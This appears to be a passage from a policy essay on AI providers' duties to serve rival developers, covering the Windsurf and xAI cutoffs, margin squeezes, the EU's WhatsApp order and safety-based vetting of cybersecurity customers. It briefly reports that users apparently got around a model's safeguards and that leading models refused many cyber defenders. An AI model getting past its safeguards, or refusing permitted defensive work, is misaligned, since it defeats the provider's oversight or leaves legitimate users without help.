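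xAI has a weaker claim than Windsurf, because it was using Claude to speed up work on a rival to Claude. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly keep other labs from using their models, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, and a rule meant to protect application developers could leave that practice alone. The contract term is much wider than the practice, however. Anthropic sells a coding agent, so almost every coding startup it supplies is arguably building a competing product, and Anthropic can choose which of them to enforce the term against. A narrower term that barred only the development of competing models would protect Anthropic's technology without giving it that choice.

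Cursor may become a test of who is similarly situated. Ramzanali and Wheeler wrote in May 2026 that SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, had signaled that it would likely buy Cursor. That would put Cursor in the position Windsurf was in a year earlier, except that by then SpaceX was also renting a lot of computing capacity to Anthropic, as The Pragmatic Engineer notes, so Anthropic would have more to lose from a dispute.

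In the same week as the xAI block, Anthropic stopped outside coding tools such as OpenCode from running on its flat-rate subscriptions. These tools had imitated Claude Code so that Anthropic's servers would accept their requests. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, said the tools caused bugs and unusual traffic that Anthropic could not diagnose, and that users often blamed Claude for the errors. He acknowledged that the new safeguards had banned some accounts by mistake and said Anthropic was reversing those bans. David Heinemeier Hansson, creator of the web framework Ruby on Rails, called the move "very customer hostile". Another developer thought a polite block was Anthropic's gentlest option.

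Cost probably mattered too. A programmer on the forum Hacker News estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use tokens worth more than $1,000 at API prices, while the top subscription cost $200. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports that Anthropic let outside tools back onto paid plans in May 2026, but with a separate monthly credit. Throughout, OpenCode could buy API access at the same list price as anyone else, but it could not offer its users the flat rate that came with Claude Code.

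### When equal prices still exclude a rival

A supplier can use that kind of gap to squeeze a rival's margin. In a hypothetical case, a provider sells its own coding app for $20 a month and charges every API customer $6 per million tokens. A rival's app uses 4 million tokens per user each month, so the rival pays $24 per user for the model alone, $4 more than it would collect by matching the provider's price.

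Charging the provider's own app the same $6 doesn't help. The app division's $24 cost would be the API division's $24 income, so the two would cancel out within the company. The company really pays only for the computing. Suppose computing costs $2 per million tokens, and each firm spends another $5 per user to run its app.

| Per user per month | Provider's own app | Rival, API at $6 | Rival, API at $3.75 |
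|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| 4 million tokens | $8 | $24 | $15 |
| Running the app | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Profit or loss | $7 | −$9 | $0 |

The provider makes money on every user, so its $20 price isn't predatory, and the rival would probably have no American antitrust claim under *linkLine*. The draft statute might not help the rival either, since the provider charges everyone the same listed price and the draft sets no ceiling on that price.

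A retail-minus rule caps what the provider may charge rivals for the model at its retail price minus the cost of running its app. With a $20 retail price, $5 in app costs and 4 million tokens per user, the cap is ($20 − $5) ÷ 4 = $3.75 per million tokens. A rival as efficient as the provider can then match the $20 price without a loss. A rival that needs 5 million tokens per user would still lose money, so the rule doesn't protect inefficient firms.

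FRAND terms limit the price as well as unequal treatment, and they can include a rule like this. They come from patent licensing, where companies promise fair terms for patents needed to follow a technical standard. A retail-minus cap stops the squeeze but lets the provider keep a high price at both levels. If it raised its app's price to $40, the cap on the API would rise to $8.75. A cost-based cap would be tighter, but someone would have to decide how much of the training cost each token should bear, and too low a figure would strengthen the investment objection. A regulator could also compare the price with what other customers have negotiated, but this would help little when they all face the same dominant supplier.

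Even retail-minus is hard to apply to real subscriptions. A $20 plan may include a chatbot, image generation and a coding agent, and the regulator would have to decide how much of the $20 pays for the agent. Some subscribers use a hundred times as many tokens as others, so the result also depends on whose usage the regulator treats as typical.

### The WhatsApp order

The European Commission faced a similar pricing problem in its case against Meta, though that case concerns access to a messaging service, not a model. Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an API, and AI companies could use it to offer assistants such as ChatGPT to WhatsApp's users. In October 2025 Meta announced a ban on general-purpose assistants other than its own Meta AI. The Commission opened an investigation in December, and the ban took effect on January 15, 2026. In March Meta let the assistants back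 in for a fee.

The fee ranged from €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message depending on the country, according to eWeek's *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe*. Sending one user 300 messages a month would have cost a rival provider about €15 to €40, whereas any fee Meta charged itself would have stayed within the company. The chief executive of the company behind Poke, one of the excluded assistants, said the fee made operating on WhatsApp as impossible as the ban had.

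The Commission agreed, and in its order it treated the fee as equivalent in practice to the earlier ban. The order, announced on June 9 in the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before October 15, 2025, including free access. Ribera said the order would last until the investigation ended or until June 2029 at the latest (*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, 2026). If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10 percent of its annual turnover.

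Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for (Chan, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). That complaint has grown stronger because Meta resumed charging businesses in general for this type of message on October 1, while AI providers in the EU still pay nothing (Meta, *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform*, 2026). Freezing the old terms was quicker than working out a fair price, but it now favors AI companies over other businesses, such as travel agencies.

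Meta also argued that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that its fees had restored real access. The Commission rejected all three arguments in its full decision, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, its law firm Slaughter and May has confirmed. The order is provisional, and an appeal of this kind has worked before. When the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health in 2001, a court suspended them within months and the Commission later withdrew them, according to the law firm Steptoe.

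Steptoe's analysis is also relevant to Windsurf. Under EU law, a first refusal to supply is generally an abuse only if rivals can't do without the product. It is easier to condemn a dominant company for withdrawing access it has already given, especially to something it chose to open to others. Anthropic withdrew Windsurf's access in this way, but the Commission would first have to show that Anthropic was dominant, and Anthropic's customers could switch models more easily than an AI assistant could find another way to reach WhatsApp's users. The distinction may discourage companies from opening their platforms, since closing them again could be hard.

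The procedure would also have been too slow for Windsurf. The order came nearly five months after Meta's ban began, although Meta had stopped charging European AI providers on May 13, after the Commission threatened to act. Windsurf lost access, changed owners and regained access in six weeks.

### Detecting a breach

Windsurf and the excluded assistants knew what had happened to them, but Ramzanali and Rajan warn that a provider could also slow a competitor's service in ways that are harder to detect. A startup can time its requests, but speed also varies with demand and request length. Lower quality is harder to prove. Suppose the model normally solves 70 percent of a startup's coding tasks, and the provider quietly substitutes a cheaper version that solves 67 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop at the usual significance level, the startup would need to run about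 3,800 tasks on each version. To show discrimination, it would also need to know what the provider's own app received, and that traffic may never pass through the public API.

The draft's publication clause wouldn't reveal this, because it covers policies and prices but not measured performance. An enforcer would need the provider's internal records of which model version answered each request and how long the request waited. When the FTC learned about the startup that lost its place in line for chips, it was conducting a study in which it could compel companies to answer. Ramzanali and Rajan leave open who would enforce the duties, suggesting the FTC, the FCC or a new agency, possibly alongside state attorneys general and private lawsuits.

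Private lawsuits would probably be least effective against partial mistreatment, because a startup that only suspects a slowdown still needs the provider and has more to lose by complaining than one that has already lost all access, as Windsurf and the AI companies excluded from WhatsApp had. An agency can avoid this problem by investigating without naming a complainant or by auditing providers at random.

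Structural separation removes much of the need to investigate whether a provider is discriminating. A provider that owns no coding app has little reason to slow one down, and it has no retail price it could use to squeeze a rival. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests that separation could mean keeping foundation model companies out of other AI markets. Narechania and Sitaraman would still keep equal-access rules alongside separation.

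If Congress had separated models from applications before 2025, OpenAI could not have tried to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic would have lost its stated reason for cutting off Windsurf's access to its models. Anthropic's dispute with xAI could still have happened, because the two companies compete in models. But separation would be very disruptive, because the labs would have to give up their coding agents, which now outsell the independent ones. A strict ban would also make OpenAI give up ChatGPT, so Congress would have to decide whether each product counts as part of the model or as an application.

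## Refusing or limiting customers for safety reasons

Even a provider with no applications of its own would sometimes have good reason to turn a customer away. Opponents of an access duty can argue as follows:

1. Model providers prevent some misuse by screening customers, restricting what they can do and closing accounts.
2. A duty to serve would expose a provider to a lawsuit each time it refused someone, so it would refuse fewer people.
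3. More people would therefore get dangerous capabilities and use them to do harm.

Cybersecurity is the best place to test this argument because Anthropic and OpenAI already tier access there, offering their least restricted models only to customers they have vetted.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI vet customers

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview. The company thought the model was so good at finding software flaws that it was too dangerous to sell openly. The program, Project Glasswing, let the organizations search their own code before attackers had a similar model. On June 2 Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company estimated that a major attack on most of these members could affect more than 100 million people. It expected many other AI companies to have comparable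 models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards.

A week later Anthropic released the next model in two versions. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, which blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity and biology and usually passes them to an older model. Only vetted partners could use the less restricted Claude Mythos 5. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that at least 95 percent of early Fable sessions never involved the older model.

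Since October 6, Anthropic has offered three tiers of access, with admission rules set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
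| Specialized | Authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

An individual applying for Defense access must show a government photo ID and describe their security work. A testing firm applying for Red Team access needs evidence such as a recognized accreditation or recent credit for reporting a vulnerability. A small firm with neither can instead show that it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers, advertises its services and has done recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized access.

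In April, OpenAI began moving from limiting what its models would do toward checking who was using them, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). It planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. The program now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key for Blue, according to OpenAI. Red, which is for advanced work, requires separate approval, and its most capable model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval.

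There is good evidence that selective access helps defenders. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October, and more than 33,000 of the total have so far been rated critical or high severity.

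But these figures don't show how many attacks the vetting prevented, and neither company appears to have published an estimate. In October Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that cyber risk had not yet fallen enough. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* accepts that the cautious release was justified, but adds that users apparently got around Fable's safeguards shortly after its release. Vetting still plausibly stops some attackers, since an anonymous criminal would find it hard to pass an identity check.

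Refusing people can also undermine safety. Many cyber defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In June, when about 200 organizations had Mythos, Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools.

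### The draft statute's exceptions

Ramzanali and Rajan want providers to be able to refuse dangerous customers. In their proposal, Ramzanali and Rajan name terrorists and criminal groups as customers a provider may turn away, and they accept that it may slow service to known spammers. Their draft statute also lists things it does not require a provider to do:

- Give access to an entity controlled by a foreign adversary. The law that the draft cites for this term covers China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and includes companies in which owners from those countries hold at least 20 percent.
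- Give access to an entity on certain federal lists, such as those for sanctions, export controls and national security risks.
- Obstruct good-faith compliance with a law, subpoena, court order or warrant.
- "Protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", or prevent or respond to security incidents.

The last item contains a drafting mistake. Because the list begins with "Nothing in this section shall be construed to require", the item literally means that providers need not protect against malicious activity. It doesn't say that they may refuse or restrict a customer to prevent it. The wording resembles exceptions in state privacy laws such as Virginia's, but those say that nothing in the law *restricts* a company's ability to take such measures.

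A court would probably guess what Congress meant, since nothing else in the draft requires providers to protect anyone. But a provider deciding whether to close a suspicious account shouldn't have to depend on a court's guess. Congress could move the item into its own sentence: "Nothing in this section prohibits a provider from refusing, limiting or suspending access where reasonably necessary to prevent serious misuse, to protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent or illegal activity, or to prevent or respond to a security incident, provided that it applies the same standard to its own products and affiliates."

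The words "serious misuse" matter because an exception for illegal activity alone might not cover tiered access. Anthropic withholds Mythos from most customers without suspecting any of them of a crime, and writing an exploit is often legal. The condition about affiliates makes the exception harder to use against competitors.

Even without this exception, the draft would let providers refuse many customers, because it forbids only unreasonable differences in how they treat similarly situated customers. A hospital's verified security team and an anonymous account holder, for example, are not similarly situated. A pure duty to serve would be riskier, though it also covers only customers who meet the published terms, which can include an identity check.

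Providers would still face some legal risk when they refuse customers. If private parties could sue, a cautious provider might admit applicants it has doubts about, because a refused customer knows whom to sue, while the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Congress could reduce this pressure by leaving enforcement to an agency, or by presuming that a refusal is reasonable if the provider followed published criteria.

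An equal-treatment rule wouldn't necessarily increase dangerous access. It doesn't affect safeguards that apply to everyone, such as Fable's blocks on cyber requests. A provider worried about lawsuits could also withdraw its restricted model from all outside customers, which would deny it to both attackers and the hospital.

### Acceptable-use policies

Providers also restrict customers through acceptable-use policies, which are contract terms that forbid certain uses of a model. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy had 69, while Cohere's and OpenAI's had 46 each. Twenty-six policies prohibited disinformation and the same number prohibited harassment, but only seven prohibited weapons-related uses. Klyman counted only explicit prohibitions, so the other 23 developers did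 not necessarily permit weapons work, and many of the policies have probably changed since April 2024.

He also found that developers use these policies to keep out competitors or whole industries, and rarely disclose how they enforce them. If a provider may set any terms it likes, a duty to serve customers who meet the published terms won't protect its rivals, because the provider can publish a term that excludes them and then refuse them lawfully. A statute would have to specify which kinds of terms justify refusal, distinguishing those that protect third parties, such as a ban on writing ransomware, from those that mainly protect the provider, such as a ban on building a competing coding tool.

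Bans on building competing *models* are harder to classify. A provider could argue that they keep dangerous capabilities away from careless laboratories, but the usual term also covers laboratories with excellent safeguards and models with no dangerous capabilities, such as a simple translation model. A safety term would specify the dangerous capability and exempt laboratories that meet security requirements.

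### The charge that restriction protects revenue

In June, Axios reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* that organizations had lobbied Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview. Axios argued that selective access gives the two companies "the best of both worlds", since they can make money from dangerous tools while keeping them from criminals. Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5.

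The prices count against the simplest version of this accusation. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so Anthropic was not charging more for the restricted model. The current pair also share a price, according to TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic would also have admitted more customers if it had wanted to maximize Mythos sales.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) notes that the first Glasswing members also included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic. Both companies have also invested billions in Anthropic, which weakens their inclusion as evidence of fairness. Anthropic's treatment of a rival with no stake in it, such as a security startup, would be stronger evidence.

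The terms in OpenAI's application form for businesses let it suspend a customer in its "sole discretion" to protect its services "or its business", which could arguably include protecting its sales. Under a nondiscrimination duty, OpenAI would still have to show that the suspension was reasonable.

### A security firm that competes with its supplier

A security company might pass every check and want to use Mythos in a product that competes with Claude Security, Anthropic's own tool for scanning code. On August 21, Claude Security began running on Mythos 5, while partners' products were "coming soon", according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

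Anthropic argues that the greatest safety risk comes from letting users instruct the model directly. Someone who receives only a list of suggested patches can't easily ask for an attack instead. Claude Security works this way, and Anthropic now accepts applications for outside defensive products that also hide the model from the user. It aims to answer these applications in about a week. It doesn't yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts.

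The restriction looks like a genuine safety measure, since Anthropic's own product follows it. Anthropic's head start is harder to justify, because a rival's tool with the same design and monitoring would have posed about the same risk in August. Anthropic could fairly say it needed time to inspect other companies' controls, but it could have started before launching its own product. A statute could require a provider to open applications to outside products by the day its own goes on sale.

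To apply, the security company also has to tell Anthropic, a competitor, what its product does, who uses it and how customers interact with it. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft bars a provider from using nonpublic information "derived from" an app to compete with it, but that wording may not cover answers on an application form. The rule should cover anything a customer discloses for a safety review.

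OpenAI lets approved security firms such as Cloudflare and Cisco build its cyber capabilities into their own products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Its standard contract forbids other customers from reselling those capabilities without written consent. OpenAI therefore decides which of its competitors can offer the strongest tools.

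### A customer suspected of distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The stronger model's provider may object for commercial reasons, because the copy will take some of its sales, or for safety reasons, because the copy may gain dangerous skills without the original's safeguards. A provider will usually have both reasons.

The draft would let a provider refuse a distiller controlled by a foreign adversary. Once Congress fixed the clause on deceptive activity, the provider could also refuse a distiller that opened accounts under false names. An American startup that collected outputs openly under its own name would fit neither exception. The provider would have to argue that the startup's breach of contract made the refusal reasonable, and a court would then have to decide whether the contract term was itself reasonable.

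Distillation is also hard to prove. A provider may have to infer it from traffic, such as a large number of systematic questions. A company testing the model before buying it, or generating examples to train a spam filter, could send similar traffic. Suppose 100 of a provider's 100,000 customers are distilling, and its detector flags 90 percent of them but also 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag 90 distillers and 999 other customers, so only about 8 percent of the flagged accounts would be distilling.

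With odds like these, a flag justifies a temporary limit on volume and a request for an explanation, but not an immediate ban. False identities, or linked accounts that split one list of questions, would justify faster action. If the provider's concern is safety, it should also act faster on questions about exploits than on questions about French grammar.

### Telling a safety reason from a pretext

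A reviewer who suspects that a safety reason is a pretext could check whether the provider refused other customers who posed the same risk but didn't compete with it. A risk assessment written before a commercial dispute is better evidence than one written after it. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf, it cited capacity and OpenAI's planned purchase of the company, so a safety explanation offered later would have deserved little weight. The reviewer should also ask whether a narrower measure, such as hiding the model from end users, would have dealt with the risk.

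Customers can rarely get this evidence themselves. Four procedures could help, and the two companies' programs for cyber models already include parts of some of them.

| Procedure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Detailed, but meeting them doesn't guarantee approval | Detailed for individuals' account security |
| Written reasons | Emails a decision, with no promise of reasons | Support can't explain the checks behind a refusal |
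| Appeal | Applicants can reapply after seven days | Some applicants can try again, but support can't override a refusal |
| Outside reviewer | US government helps vet the top tier | None offered to rejected applicants |

Anthropic's appeal process for this program seems to have become weaker. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said the company expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and offered an appeal form. The current rules tell rejected applicants to reapply. Customers whose whole account has been closed can still appeal, but only to Anthropic's own safety staff, according to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*.

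Appeals are useful because providers can remove customers' access by mistake. OpenAI removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue because of a technical error in its verification process. It apologized and asked them to apply again, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

Publishing criteria for refusing customers takes little effort and prevents many disputes, but a provider can apply the criteria selectively. Giving written reasons exposes weak excuses, though a detailed explanation might show an attacker how to avoid detection. Internal appeals are better at correcting honest mistakes than at detecting pretexts, because the company is reviewing its own motives.

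An outside reviewer is the best protection against providers using safety as a pretext, because the reviewer can see confidential evidence and compare a refused applicant with the ones the provider accepted. The law could let the provider suspend an account first and require a review within, say, ten days, so that a dangerous account does not stay open during a dispute. The customer would receive a short explanation, and the reviewer would receive the full file. The government already helps Anthropic vet its top tier, so involving outsiders is feasible, although officials may have their own reasons to favor or exclude someone.

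### Is it safer to have few providers?

If only a few companies sell the most capable models, a government has fewer companies to inspect, and a dangerous customer has fewer places to go after a refusal. Narechania and Sitaraman want to limit the power of concentrated AI companies, but they too suggest screening customers at the model layer. An access duty can allow such screening, as long as providers screen all similar applicants the same way.

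Narechania and Sitaraman warn that when production depends on one company or location, its failure can affect critical infrastructure and the wider economy. They also fear that a few firms will gain outsized political influence.

An episode in June 2026 supports both arguments. The US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and on June 12 Anthropic announced that it had disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. A single order was enough to withdraw a potentially dangerous model, but it also cut off the defenders Mythos 5 was meant to help. The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026) reports that two weeks later the government let more than 100 trusted companies and institutions use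 Mythos 5.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set by statute, according to Defensemirror.com's *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026). A startup that loses access to Claude could reasonably ask Anthropic for a similar process.

An access duty would make a provider's decisions easier to challenge, but it wouldn't create another provider. If it led more businesses to build on the same model, an outage or a newly discovered flaw could affect more of them at once. Rules that make it easier to switch models would reduce this risk more directly.

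### Competition among applications and racing among model builders

Some people worry that more competition in AI will lead companies to cut safety testing so they can release first. This worry is about the companies that build the models, while an access duty promotes competition among applications, such as two coding tools that run on the same model. The duty could still increase or reduce racing among model builders.

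A nondiscrimination duty might reduce racing by giving application developers less reason to train their own models. It might also increase racing, because if every developer can get the best model on equal terms and switch easily, a provider that releases a slightly better one will win customers sooner, which makes releasing first more valuable. There seem to be no measurements of either effect.

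Providers can still delay a release, even under competitive pressure. In August 2026 OpenAI postponed Astra after the model showed critical hacking abilities in safety tests. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft wouldn't have forced OpenAI to release it, because the draft governs how a provider treats its customers and doesn't require it to release a model.

A strict ban on self-preferencing could discourage providers from testing a model on a small scale before releasing it widely. Suppose a provider wants to try a new model in its own coding app for a month before opening the API. If the law treats this as favoritism, the provider may release the model to everyone before it understands the risks, but allowing it gives the app a month's lead over every competitor. Congress could let the provider test the model with its own staff and a limited group of unpaid users, but require it to offer outside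 developers access on equal terms once it starts selling the model in its own app.
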